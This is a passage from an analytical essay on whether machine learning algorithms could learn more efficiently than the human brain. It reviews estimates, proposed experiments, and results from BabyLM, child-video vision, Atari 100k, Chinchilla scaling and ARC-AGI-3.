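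The most obvious change in conditions is that far more energy is available. The brain makes up 2% of an adult's body weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy, and about 60% in newborns. Since companies can use far more energy than our ancestors could, we should expect some room to improve on the brain's sample efficiency by using more computation. But food shortages give us no reason to expect room for better compute efficiency. An algorithm that learned equally well with less computation would have saved food, so selection would have favoured it if evolution could produce it.

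The difference between what we want and what natural selection favored matters for tasks that selection did not act on, such as programming. Bostrom and colleagues use memory as an example. A better long-term memory might be good for us even if it reduced our ancestors' chances of reproducing, but we should then ask what the disadvantage was. Mice that scientists engineered to have better memories were also more sensitive to pain. For learning in general, what we want and what selection favored mostly agree, since an animal that learned more from the same experience would usually have benefited. Bostrom and colleagues distinguish general learning abilities, which selection acted on, from mathematics and literacy, which it hardly affected. The difference in goals therefore makes it plausible that a brain with different interests could learn mathematics faster, but it is a weak reason to expect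 a better learning algorithm.

The best reason to expect that a much better learner than the brain is possible is that natural selection couldn't reach some designs. Bostrom and colleagues describe how selection can get stuck when every small change makes things worse. People might be better off without an appendix, but a smaller appendix becomes infected more easily, so selection can't gradually shrink it away. The brain's learning algorithm could be stuck in the same way if its wiring and learning rules suit each other and changing either alone does harm. Selection may be unable to reach other designs at all. For example, a computer can copy a trained network in minutes, but no animal can copy what it has learned directly into another animal's brain.

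Bostrom and colleagues add that this explanation fails if natural selection could have achieved the same result by other means. Synapses probably can't run backpropagation the way a computer does, but local learning rules might work nearly as well, and only measurements can show how much worse they are. Even a good explanation only removes one reason to doubt that a better algorithm exists, and researchers would still have to find one.

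### Davidson and Houlden's estimate

To estimate how far a learner could surpass the brain, Davidson and Houlden list seven ways to improve on human learning and guess how much each could contribute.

| Possible improvement | Estimated factor | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| Give a smaller network much more experience | 10–100,000 | Data |
| Spend more of the time on relevant material | 3–10 | Data |
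| Use better teaching material | 3–300 | Data |
| Remove the brain's physical constraints | 3–100 | Algorithm |
| Combine the best of human variation | 3–10 | Algorithm |
| Make fundamental improvements to the algorithm | 3–30 | Algorithm |
| Let learners share thoughts directly | 3–10 | Coordination |

Multiplying all seven gives a range from about 7,000 to 90 trillion, or roughly 4 to 14 factors of ten. Davidson and Houlden lower the top to 10 factors of ten, partly because some improvements may overlap, and multiplying them would count the same gain twice. Their final range is 10,000 to 10 billion.

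The three algorithmic factors multiply to between 27 and 30,000, and the three data factors multiply to between 90 and 300,000,000. At the high end, better data contributes 10,000 times as much as a better algorithm. Davidson and Houlden don't say which factors they reduced to avoid double counting. If we shrink all of them in proportion, the algorithm's maximum contribution falls from 30,000 to about 1,600.

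### The data factors

The largest factor has the most explicit calculation behind it. The researcher Tamay Besiroglu calculated for Davidson and Houlden that a network of the right size could match the brain with about 30,000 times less computation, or about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP instead of 10²⁴. The calculation relies on the Chinchilla scaling law, which may not hold for brains.

This network would learn from more experience than a person does. Training takes about six operations for each connection and data point, and under the law a network should get 20 data points per connection. A network with N connections therefore needs 6 × N × 20N operations, which equals 3 × 10¹⁹ when N is about 500 million. It would receive about 10 billion data points, ten times as many as Davidson and Houlden attribute to a human lifetime. At one per second, that is about 300 years of experience. The largest improvement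 on their list therefore improves compute efficiency but makes sample efficiency ten times worse.

The low estimate for relevant material is a factor of three, because an expert spends at most about eight hours a day on focused learning in her field and a machine could spend 24. The higher figure of ten assumes that much of the other material she learned, such as history and poetry, contributed little to her expertise. The range for teaching quality is a guess. A brilliant teacher surely helps people learn faster, but Davidson and Houlden cite no measurement that would distinguish a threefold gain from a 300-fold one.

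### The algorithmic factors

The physical constraints are real, but the size of their effect is uncertain. Signals in the brain travel slowly, its learning rules are local, and it can't share weights between parts of a network. Weight sharing lets an artificial network use the same weights to look for an edge in every part of a picture, so learning from an edge in one corner improves edge detection everywhere. The brain has to adjust separate synapses for each part of the visual field. Cannell agrees about this handicap in *Brain Efficiency* and says it makes the brain's learning from data more impressive, but a better learner could still be possible.

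On the other side, Davidson and Houlden mention that evolution developed the brain's algorithm and hardware together, while AI researchers have to fit their algorithms to chips with their own constraints, such as limited access to memory. They say the size of the overall effect is hard to know, and offer 3 to 100 as a possibility.

The estimate from human variation assumes that combining all the best mutations, and making more changes of the same kind, could raise intelligence by over 100 IQ points. Davidson and Houlden roughly calculate that doubling the computation in a lifetime of learning adds about 30 IQ points. At that rate, a gain of 100 points would be equivalent to using 2^(100/30), or about ten times, as much computation. But a difference in IQ could also come from a larger brain, better health or a stronger interest in ideas, rather than from a better learning algorithm.

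Cannell doubts that human variation leaves so much room. In the discussion under *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he argues that about 100 billion people have lived, and none seems to have been ten times as able as the mathematician John von Neumann. But 100 billion people are a tiny sample of the possible combinations of genes. Suppose that 1,000 genetic variants each add the same small amount to intelligence, and each person has a 50% chance of having each one. The average person has 500 of them, with a standard deviation of about 16, so the luckiest of 100 billion people would have only about 606. So even if no one has far surpassed von Neumann, that doesn't show that people have reached a ceiling. A person with all 1,000 might not get the full benefit, though, because variants that help separately may stop helping when combined.

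The range for fundamental improvements has the least support. Davidson and Houlden base it on the blindness of evolution and the small size of the genome, neither of which would limit engineers. They suggest that engineers could eventually write knowledge directly into a machine, which would improve its prior rather than its learning algorithm. They again say it is hard to know how big the gain would be. Their last factor, coordination, concerns how well large teams work together, not how efficiently a single learner learns.

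### What the total means

Davidson and Houlden admit to guesswork and concede that the gains would be much bigger than any on record. The best historical example they know of is a hundredfold drop over three years in the computation needed to train a model as good as GPT-2. But they think physical constraints and fundamental improvements could each plausibly matter more than their upper figures allow.

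Davidson and Houlden use the range to describe how much more capable a learner could become with the same amount of computation, expressed as the extra computation that would otherwise be needed. Compute efficiency is usually measured instead by how little computation could produce a learner as capable as a person. If the range measured that, its top would imply that a machine could learn everything an adult knows with 10¹⁴ FLOP, as much as they think a brain does in a tenth of a second. Even the bottom would imply 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 28 hours of a brain's computation. They think the possible reduction in computation for a learner as capable as a person could be much smaller, and they give no figure for it.

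## What evidence would show that an algorithm learns better than the brain

Davidson and Houlden had to guess at most of their factors because there are few measurements of how much better than the brain a learning algorithm could be. Four kinds of result would help: a machine learning better than an animal from the same experience, a brain falling short of an ideal learner, a network learning better without one of biology's constraints, or breeding producing animals that learn better than usual.

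### A machine with an animal's experience

The most direct evidence would be a machine that learned a task faster than people or animals do, with no more experience and no better prior. The task should be one that natural selection acted on, such as recognising objects by sight. Brains have suitable priors and motivation for these tasks, so a poor result for the brain would be harder to explain away than one in mental arithmetic.

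If the machine only matched the brain on that task, the result would suggest a better algorithm only when the machine clearly had a weaker prior and used no more computation than the brain.

Newborn chicks suit this kind of test because researchers can control everything the chicks see from hatching. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) explains that this is impossible with most newborn animals. In one experiment, each chick spent its first week in a chamber where the only object was a virtual shape on a screen, rotating through 60 degrees. In the second week, researchers tested whether the chick recognised the shape from other angles. For *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023), the researchers sent a simulated agent around a virtual copy of the chamber, recorded what it saw and trained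 vision programs on the recording.

Even this careful design could mislead. The recording lasted a little over two hours (80,000 images at ten per second), but the main program went through it 100 times, equivalent to about nine days of viewing. To find out what the program had learned, the researchers then trained a simple classifier on 11,000 labelled images. In the main comparison, these images covered 11 of the 12 ranges of angles, whereas each chick had seen its shape from one range and never received a label. A good score could therefore come partly from the classifier's extra training. The researchers also ran a stricter version in which the classifier trained on a single range. The starting points are harder to compare, because the program began with random weights and a chick hatches with a brain that natural selection has prepared for seeing.

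### A brain compared with an ideal learner

Statistical efficiency allows researchers to judge a brain without building a machine to compete with it. Fisher (1922) defined the efficiency of a statistic as the proportion of the available relevant information that it uses. Suppose that an archer aims at a hidden point, and the arrows miss to the left or right by amounts that follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation σ. Two people with no prior idea of where the point is estimate its position from n arrows. One takes the mean. The other takes the median, the position with half the arrows on each side. The variances of their estimates are

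mean: σ²/n  median: about πσ²/(2n) when n is large.

The mean of 100 arrows has a variance of σ²/100. The median of n arrows has a variance of about πσ²/(2n), so it takes about 157 arrows for the median to match the mean. No learner without prior knowledge of the point can do better than the mean on normal data, so the median's efficiency is 100/157, or about 64%.

Both people see the same arrows, know the same things about how arrows scatter, and are trying to answer the same question. They differ only in what they do with the numbers, so the 36% loss of information must come from the procedure.

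Researchers can apply the same calculation to a brain. Suppose the arrows scatter with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and people who have seen 50 of them typically miss the right spot by 2 cm. The ideal learner's typical error after n arrows is 10/√n cm, which reaches 2 cm after 25 arrows, so people's efficiency is 50%. An algorithm with the same prior would therefore need at least 25 arrows to match the accuracy people reach with 50.

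Measuring efficiency correctly requires knowing what the learner expected at the start. Ben's efficiency seemed to be 2% but was really 100%, because he expected fair coins. Errors unrelated to learning also affect the measurement. If people's hands shake by 1 cm when they point, learning accounts for only √(2² − 1²), or about 1.7 cm, of their 2 cm error. The ideal learner would need 33 arrows to get its error down to 1.7 cm, so people's efficiency rises to 67%.

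Low efficiency also doesn't show that anyone could build an ideal learner. One that only has to take an average is easy to build, but one that learns a language might have to weigh more possible explanations than any computer could handle.

### Removing a biological constraint

Engineers can measure how much a constraint affects learning by training two versions of a network, with and without it, on the same examples from the same starting point. The constrained version might use a local learning rule, and the other backpropagation. If the unconstrained version reached the same accuracy from fewer examples, and used no more computation, the constraint would be making learning worse.

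Both networks are artificial, however, and the brain's own local rule may be much better than the one the engineers chose. A local rule may also work badly with layouts and step sizes that suit backpropagation, so a fair comparison would put equal effort into finding good settings for each.

Some human limits have little to do with the learning algorithm. Griffiths names three that people face and machines needn't: limited time, limited computation and limited communication. A machine without the first two limits gets more experience or more computation, and machines without the third can share what they learn directly. If a thousand robots practise for an hour each and pool the results, they have 1,000 hours of experience between them, and a comparison with one person has to include all of it.

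### Breeding better learners

If selective breeding could produce rats that learn better than ordinary rats, then the ordinary rat brain does not learn as well as a rat brain can. To test this, breeders would mate the best learners in each generation and compare their descendants with a line from the same ancestors that mated at random. Both lines would need the same food, upbringing and practice. Inherited differences in learning among animals not bred for it could provide similar evidence.

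But rats that do well in a maze might be hungrier or less fearful, see better, or have inherited a better prior for mazes. To rule these explanations out, the advantage would have to appear on several unrelated tasks with different rewards and senses. Better learning might also have a drawback, like the sensitivity to pain in the mice engineered for better memory, but the experiment would still show that a brain can learn better than the usual one.

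A failure to breed better learners would be much weaker evidence. Selection can act only on inherited differences, as Bhui, Dorst and colleagues explain in *The roots of rationality*, and breeders have only the variants that already exist in their animals or arise by chance. They would probably miss the same designs that natural selection couldn't reach.

### An experiment with invented rules

Researchers can't give an adult and a machine identical priors, but they can choose a task that is new to both. *Comparing Reinforcement Learning and Human Learning using the Game of Hidden Rules* (Pulick, Menkov and colleagues, 2023) describes a suitable game. The player clears coloured shapes from a six-by-six board by moving each one into one of four buckets at the corners. A hidden rule determines which moves are allowed. It might assign each shape to its own bucket, or require the player to use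 the buckets in clockwise order. The player finds out only whether each move was allowed.

Their study compared about 25 people per rule with two learning programs, but it didn't test the learning algorithm alone. The programs started with random weights, while the people had a lifetime of experience with shapes and sequences. The researchers also scored people by how soon they made ten correct moves in a row, but scored the programs by their total errors over thousands of games.

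*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) accepts a similar objection to comparisons on video games, and replies that machines should have to face new tasks as people do, with rich prior knowledge. An experiment on learning algorithms could take up that suggestion as follows:

1. The researchers publish several families of rules in advance. Three could use the board, with rules about shape or colour, position, and the order of buckets. Two could be quite different, such as the grammar of an invented language and the position of a hidden point among scattered dots.
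2. People and machines read the same instructions and practise on the same 50 rules from each family. A second group of each practises on only five, which shows how much the preparation matters.
3. A computer then draws new rules at random, so that neither learner's prior can contain the answers.
4. Both learners first make some moves without feedback. If either group does better than chance, its prior already favours that rule, and the researchers leave the rule out for both.
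5. Learning begins, and every move with feedback counts as one observation. In the board games, the score is the number of moves before the first run of ten correct ones. If one bucket in four is right, ten guesses in a row succeed about once in a million times. If two in four are right, the run has to be 20 moves long to be as unlikely.
6. The researchers report the machine's computation in FLOP, including any replay of old moves or practice in a simulation, and the time each person takes. At 1e15 FLOP per second, ten minutes of a person's time comes to 6e17 FLOP, though this is very uncertain.

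The researchers can also calculate how well an ideal learner would do. Suppose the rule assigns each of four shapes to one of four buckets at random, independently of the others. A learner that knows this and never repeats a failed move needs one, two or three moves to find out where a shape goes, because three failures leave only one bucket. The average is (1 + 2 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.25 moves, or nine for all four shapes. The learner's run of correct moves would begin after about eight, because the last of the nine, if correct, is part of the run. If people's runs began after 32 moves on average, their efficiency would be about 8/32, or 25%.

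The way the board is encoded is part of the program's prior. *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules* (Mathew, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of encoding the same board. One gives the program a separate map for each colour and shape, so the program has to work out that a red mark and a square mark in the same place belong to one piece. The other lists each piece with its colour, shape and position, which also reduces the number of possible moves from 144 to 36. The experiment should use both encodings and report both results.

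Practice on 50 rules won't offset an adult's lifetime of experience. Unfamiliar material can reduce the influence of that experience, and *Model Human Learners* (2025) reports on a puzzle with boxes and arrows designed for this purpose. People improved much more slowly on the puzzle than on fractions. But simulated learners did too, so slow learning doesn't prove that a task has removed the influence of people's prior knowledge.

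Some learners might also do well because they choose informative moves. To check this, some people and machines could watch a recording of another player's moves and then predict which new moves the game would allow. The experiment would also need many participants. *Can We Distinguish Machine Learning from Human Learning?* (2019) warns that the difficulty of a rule can depend strongly on the order of the examples, and that averaging over individual differences may take hundreds of volunteers.

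If machines needed fewer observations than people in most families of tasks, with no more practice and no more computation, the most likely explanation would be that they have a better learning algorithm.

### Why one family of tasks is not enough

An algorithm can beat the brain on one kind of task simply because its assumptions suit that task. Suppose a rule sends each of four shapes left or right, and all 16 possible rules are equally likely. After a learner finds out where three of the shapes go, two rules still fit, and they disagree about the fourth shape. Any algorithm will be right about that shape half the time, whatever its method.

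The *no-free-lunch theorem* generalises this example. Averaged over all possible worlds, every learning algorithm predicts unseen cases equally well. An algorithm can do better than chance only by assuming something about the world, and as Bhui and colleagues put it, every such assumption is misleading in some environment. The theorem doesn't rule out an algorithm that beats the brain at everything people care about, because real tasks are a tiny part of all possible tasks and share a lot of structure.

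Even small changes in the data can reverse which procedure is better. According to *Example of efficiency for mean vs. median*, the median is more efficient than the mean when extreme values are common. Gerstenberger and Vogel (2014), in *On the Efficiency of Gini's Mean Difference*, describe a similar result, published by the statistician John Tukey in 1960, about two measures of spread, the standard deviation and the mean deviation. On normal data, the mean deviation is 88% as efficient as the standard deviation, but it becomes the more efficient one if even 1% of the data come from a normal distribution three times as wide.

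Pulick and colleagues also found that people had about equal difficulty with the shape, position and sequence rules, whereas both programs learned the position rule most easily and the shape rule least easily. The researchers think the programs struggled with shape because the encoding didn't capture the similarity between a star in one corner and a star in another. When they relaxed the sequence rules to allow more moves, the programs learned faster but people did worse, perhaps because people had fewer rejected moves to learn from. A researcher who tested only one family of rules could therefore find a much larger or smaller gap between people and machines than on other rules.

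### Results that would not count

Some of the most impressive achievements of machines are not evidence of a better learning algorithm:

- Superhuman play after millions of games doesn't count, because the machine has had far more experience than any person could.
- Greater speed doesn't count, because a computer can finish its training in a day and still need many more examples and much more computation than a person.
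- A wider store of facts doesn't count, because a model that has processed thousands of times as much text should know more even if it learns less from each page.
- A high score on a test that may have been in the training data doesn't count, because nobody can tell how many observations the model needed.

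## How well machines learn from human-sized amounts of experience

The amount of text that companies use to train language models doesn't show how little text a model could learn from, because, as Knoche points out, giving a model new text is usually cheaper than making it learn more from each page. To find out, researchers have to limit a machine to roughly the experience a person gets, and several groups have done so for language, vision and video games.

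### Language from 100 million words

The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly competition to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, about as many as a child has encountered by age twelve or thirteen. Another category allows only 10 million. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) says that large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as children do, and still do worse than people on many tests.

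Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report the results of the 2025 competition. These are the average scores on its language tests, which cover grammar, reading comprehension and knowledge of the world:

| Model | Trained on 10 million words | Trained on 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner (best version) | 57.3 | 63.0 |
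| Best new entry in 2025 | 58.3 | 58.4 |

GPT-BERT did better with 10 million words than GPT-2 did with 100 million. A better training method therefore helped more than a tenfold increase in text. The organisers trained GPT-2 as a deliberately simple baseline, though, which may exaggerate the difference. GPT-2 learns only to predict each token from the tokens before it, while GPT-BERT also learns to fill in hidden tokens using the words on both sides. The best new entry with 10 million words, AMLM, also learns to fill in hidden tokens, and its training mostly hides the ones the model currently predicts worst.

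Methods that imitate childhood more closely were less successful. Many teams arranged their text from easy to hard, but this brought little improvement. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no model that learned with help from a larger "teacher" model beat the best models that learned from text alone. No model that trained on pictures as well as text beat the organisers' baselines. These failures don't show that sight and conversation are useless to children. Captioned photographs are very different from what a child sees, and Charpentier and colleagues say the processed form in which they supplied the pictures may have held the models back.

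How close BabyLM models come to people depends on the test. In one grammar test, a model must give a higher probability to the correct sentence in each pair. Some BabyLM models do about as well on this test as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. On a collection of comprehension tasks, they still fall short of both Llama and people.

They also learn very little about the world, and do badly on questions that most twelve-year-olds would find easy. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes models that learn how to divide words into pieces instead of using a fixed list. With 100 million words of training text, this raised one model's average score from 49.4 to 53.7, where guessing would give 42.9. But the improved model got only 55% on a test of everyday knowledge with two options per question. In another test, the model reads about someone moving objects between boxes and has to choose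 what is in one of them from five answers. It was right 22% of the time, and three of the four models in the comparison did worse than guessing. The wrong answers include things that used to be in the box, so a model that just picks recently mentioned objects will often be wrong.

BabyLM models also can't reliably learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt, the ability that makes large models seem to learn quickly once they have a rich prior. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier research in which the parts of a network that make this possible developed only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A twelve-year-old can copy a new procedure from an example after hearing or reading perhaps a fortieth as many words.

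The competition matches the number of words a child encounters but not the amount of computation her brain does. The 100-million-word version of GPT-BERT has about 120 million parameters and processed about 1.6 billion tokens, including repeats. At six operations per parameter and token, its training took about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. If the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the rate Davidson and Houlden use, a child's brain does about 300,000 times as much computation in twelve years. Much of that computation goes into seeing and moving, but a BabyLM model may still fall short partly because it is small.

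So far, more computation has helped only sometimes. In the 2024 competition, entries that used more of it tended to score higher. The organisers then limited entries to about ten passes through the text, because they thought it implausible that a child goes over everything she hears hundreds of times. In 2025 they found no strong link between computation and scores among the models that trained on text alone. But every entry used so much less computation than a brain does that the results don't show what a much larger network could do.

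### Vision and words from a child's camera

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, a 2024 paper in Science, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on recordings of what one child saw and heard. They used 61 hours of video from a camera that the child sometimes wore on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months, with transcripts of what people said around him. The network learned to match each utterance to the images recorded at the same moment. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, it chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

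The network's 61 hours of experience were only about 1% of the time the child was awake over those months. But some of its work was easier, because the transcripts had already divided speech into words, which a baby has to do alone, and the test pictures came from the same child's recordings. Its score fell to about 35% on photographs of single objects against a white background.

Also in 2024, Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained networks on 200 hours of one child's video, without any words, to test whether a network needs built-in knowledge of objects to learn from such material. Across a range of tests, their best networks averaged about 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs. *The BabyView dataset*, by Bria Long and colleagues, adds 493 hours of sharper video from more children. Networks trained on it improved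 with more hours of video, but they did worse than networks trained on carefully selected material, especially in vision.

These results show that a general network can learn some words and visual categories from a small sample of ordinary childhood, so children may not need special inborn knowledge for this part of learning. But a two-year-old still does better than these networks, and can recognise a ball in almost any setting. Nobody has trained a network on everything a child sees in two years, so we don't know how much of the gap more video would close.

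### Atari games after two hours of play

Researchers can give a person and a program about the same amount of practice at a video game. The Atari 100k test allows a program 100,000 actions, or roughly two hours of play, in each of 26 games. The human scores come from a games tester who also practised each game for about two hours. To combine results across games, researchers rescale each score so that 0 is random play and 1 is the tester's score.

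EfficientZero V2 averaged 2.43 on this scale, with a median of 1.29. By Knoche's count, it beat the tester in only 15 of the 26 games, and some of its wins and losses were very large.

| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human tester |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Climber | 112,000 | 36,000 |
| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,500 |
| Demon Attack | 23,000 | 2,000 |
| Alien | 1,500 | 7,100 |
| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| Private Eye | 100 | about 70,000 |

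Very high scores in a few games explain the high average. A program that scored 7 in one game and 0 in six others would average 1 and appear equal to a person.

In nine games, the tester beat every deep-learning program in the comparison. Several of these games give rewards rarely, and only after a long series of correct actions. In Private Eye, for example, a detective has to search a city for clues and take them to the right places. Others, such as Alien and Ms. Pac-Man, require the player to cover a large maze systematically. In Freeway, a chicken has to wait for gaps in the traffic. Most of the games that programs win easily need fast reactions and give points constantly.

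Knoche thinks people do better at the difficult games because they already know what such games are about. This fits Dubey and colleagues' finding that people slow down when they can't tell what things in a game mean. The way the program explores may matter too. An earlier program, Agent57, received extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations and beat the human score in all 57 games of a larger Atari set, but it needed vastly more than two hours of play. It isn't clear how much such a reward would help within two hours.

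The average score has not improved quickly since. TWISTER, a 2025 program by Maxime Burchi and Radu Timofte, practises in a learned simulation but doesn't search ahead when it chooses a move. With the same amount of play, it averaged 1.62, a record for programs that don't search ahead but well below EfficientZero V2.

### How much data an infinitely large network would save

If the brain needs less data because it is larger than today's models, a scaling law should tell us roughly how much its size helps. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla law in 2022 to more than 400 language models:

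L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's error at predicting text, measured as the logarithm of its perplexity. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited size and data, A/N^α is the extra error from limited size, and B/D^β is the extra error from limited data.

Suppose a developer has chosen N and D to get the lowest error from a fixed amount of computation. We can work out how much less data an infinitely large network would need to reach the same error:

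1. Training takes about 6ND operations, so with fixed computation, a network that is 1% larger has to train on about 1% less data. At the best balance, the benefit of the extra size exactly cancels the harm from the lost data. This happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β.
2. The error from limited size is then β/α times the error from limited data. Together they come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.
3. In an infinitely large network, the error from limited size disappears. The error from limited data can therefore grow to fill the whole amount, so if D′ is the new number of tokens, B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.
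4. The saving in data is D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents were α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which give a saving of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5 times. Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the fit in 2024 to roughly α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which give 2.05^(1/0.366), or about 7.1 times. The other constants cancel out, so the saving is the same for small and large models.

A finite increase in size saves even less. Patel assumes that leading models have about 5 trillion parameters and that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses is equivalent to one parameter. Having 20 times as many parameters would reduce the data a network needs by a factor of only about 4 to 4.5, depending on the constants.

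Patel rounds the data saved by making a model infinitely large to about a factor of ten. Since he believes that people are thousands to millions of times more sample efficient than models, he concludes that people must follow a different scaling curve. On his view, the brain is a learner whose error falls faster as it gets more data, or starts lower, rather than just a very large version of a current model. He adds that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result. This is true of the published fits but not in general. If α and β were both 0.1, the saving would be a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000.

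The calculation also assumes that developers chose the best balance of model size and training data. Many train a smaller model on more text because a small model is cheaper to use. Suppose a developer used ten times as many tokens per parameter as the law recommends for the same computation. More of that model's error would come from its limited size, and an infinitely large network could match it with about one-thirtieth of the data. This would still leave most of Patel's gap.

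A more serious problem is that the law describes a single pass through the training text, which gives a network little chance to memorise the text instead of learning general patterns. Hoffmann and colleagues trained their models on 5 to 500 billion tokens, whereas Patel estimates that a person encounters 200 million by adulthood. The law has no term for the effects of repeated passes through a small text. A huge network might start to memorise the text and perform worse than the law predicts, or it might learn more from the second and third passes and perform better.

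Comparing models with people also changes what counts as equal performance. The 8.5-fold saving keeps the error at predicting text the same, but people predicted text worse than models did in Shlegeris and colleagues' games. For 200 million tokens and an infinitely large network, both versions of the Chinchilla law give a perplexity of about 40, and nobody has measured people's perplexity well enough to tell whether they do better. People's advantage over models is clearest in what they can do with what they have heard, which the law doesn't measure. Patel may be right that people follow a different curve, but to show it he would need a measure on which people and models reach the same level.

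### Methods that use more computation and less text

The simplest way to get more from a text is to train on it again. Knoche reports that four passes through the same data can reduce the error on new text almost as much as one pass through four times as much data. Both take about the same amount of computation.

In Yang and colleagues' *synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, a model writes extra training text based on existing documents. Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, so it doesn't directly use the fact that two documents may express the same idea in different ways. To write a new document related to an existing one, the model has to infer what the existing one is about. Yang and colleagues tested the method on models with 3 and 6 billion parameters, using up to a trillion tokens. Their comparison model also went over its text repeatedly, so repetition alone doesn't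 explain the improvement. Their best result was about 60% of the benefit of having 20 times as much text. If test scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data, that equals the benefit of having about six times as much text (20^0.6 ≈ 6).

Lee and colleagues trained their models on patterns from *cellular automata* before training them on text. Cellular automata are grids of cells that change step by step according to a simple rule about each cell's neighbours. Each pattern follows a new, randomly chosen rule, so a model can predict what comes next only by working out the rule from what it has seen so far. The researchers used a file-compression program to remove patterns that were too regular or too chaotic. The models later reached a perplexity on ordinary text up to about 6% lower than models without this preparation. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers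 reset the models' attention layers, which relate different parts of a text to each other. The models had probably learned a general tendency to look for rules in their context. The preparation improved their prior rather than their learning algorithm, and it used no human text.

Konwoo Kim and colleagues asked how far such savings could go with unlimited computation. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), they trained networks on 200 million tokens, the number that Patel thinks a person encounters by adulthood. More passes over the text and larger networks helped at first, but then the networks began to memorise the text and did worse on new text. The researchers prevented this by penalising large weights about 30 times as strongly as usual. They reduced the error further by training several networks separately and averaging their predictions. Extrapolating to unlimited computation,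 they estimated that the combined method would need about a fifth as much data as their original method.

That experiment shows two ways the Chinchilla law can fail when data is scarce. A larger network isn't always better, and some improvements come from changes the law doesn't include. But the experiment saved far too little data to close the gap Patel describes. The savings from these methods can't simply be multiplied together, because several of them work by training more thoroughly on the same text. If Knoche is right that computation can make up for most of the missing sample efficiency, it will have to do so through methods that nobody has yet tested on this scale, or by giving models other kinds of experience.

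### ARC-AGI-3

Machines have come much closer to people in learning the rules of unfamiliar games. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests AI systems on new problems, introduced a set of such games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game takes place on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares, and nothing moves until the player acts. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. The designers used only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as objects that bump into each other, symmetry, gravity and creatures with goals. They left out letters, numbers, keys and colours with a conventional meaning.

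According to *Schema* (2026), there are 25 public games, 55 that ARC Prize uses for its own tests and 55 that it keeps for competitions. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and each game was solved by some of them, though not necessarily by everyone who tried it. The human baseline for a level counts only the players who completed it.

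The score depends on how many actions a program needs. *VISTA* (2026) sets out the current formula. If people needed h actions for a level and the program needs a, its score for the level is

(h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

Suppose the median player who completed a level needed 30 actions. A program that needs 60 scores 25% on that level, and one that needs 300 scores 1%. A program that needs 27 or fewer gets the maximum of 115%. Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the first counts once, the second twice and so on, for a total of 21. A program that completes only the first three levels can score at most 6/21, or 29%, even if it plays them perfectly. A program can't score more than 100% on any game.

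ARC-AGI-3 is unusually useful for judging sample efficiency because every action is also an observation. Early scores should be interpreted with some care, though, because on 14 April 2026 ARC Prize changed the human baseline from the second-best player to the median player, raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115% and issued new versions of fifteen games (*Workspace Optimization*, 2026).

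Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen quickly. In March, the best model scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize's revised figure for the best model at release is 0.50%.

| Model | Date | ARC Prize's standard harness | Developer's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's test) |
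| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

A *harness* is the software that connects a model to the game. In the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that Sol's reasoning disappeared after every action. The developer's settings keep the reasoning and summarise long histories instead of cutting them off. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports wrongly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though the two models took the test under different conditions.

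The standard harness is better for comparing models with each other, but the developer's settings are fairer for comparing them with people, because a person who forgot her reasoning after every move would also learn a game slowly. With the developer's settings, Astra scored 96.7% even when the testers set its reasoning effort to "none", so memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model has worked out how a game behaves, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person or better. ARC Prize had expected machines to need many more actions than people, even in games they could solve.

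A separate system shows the same pattern. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes a program that completed 143 of the 183 public levels in one run. It matched or beat the human baseline on 66% of the levels it completed, and lost most of its points on levels it never solved. Its best full run scored 63.5%, but the developers measured this themselves on public games, so it isn't comparable with ARC Prize's results.

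### How much pretraining helps with ARC-AGI-3

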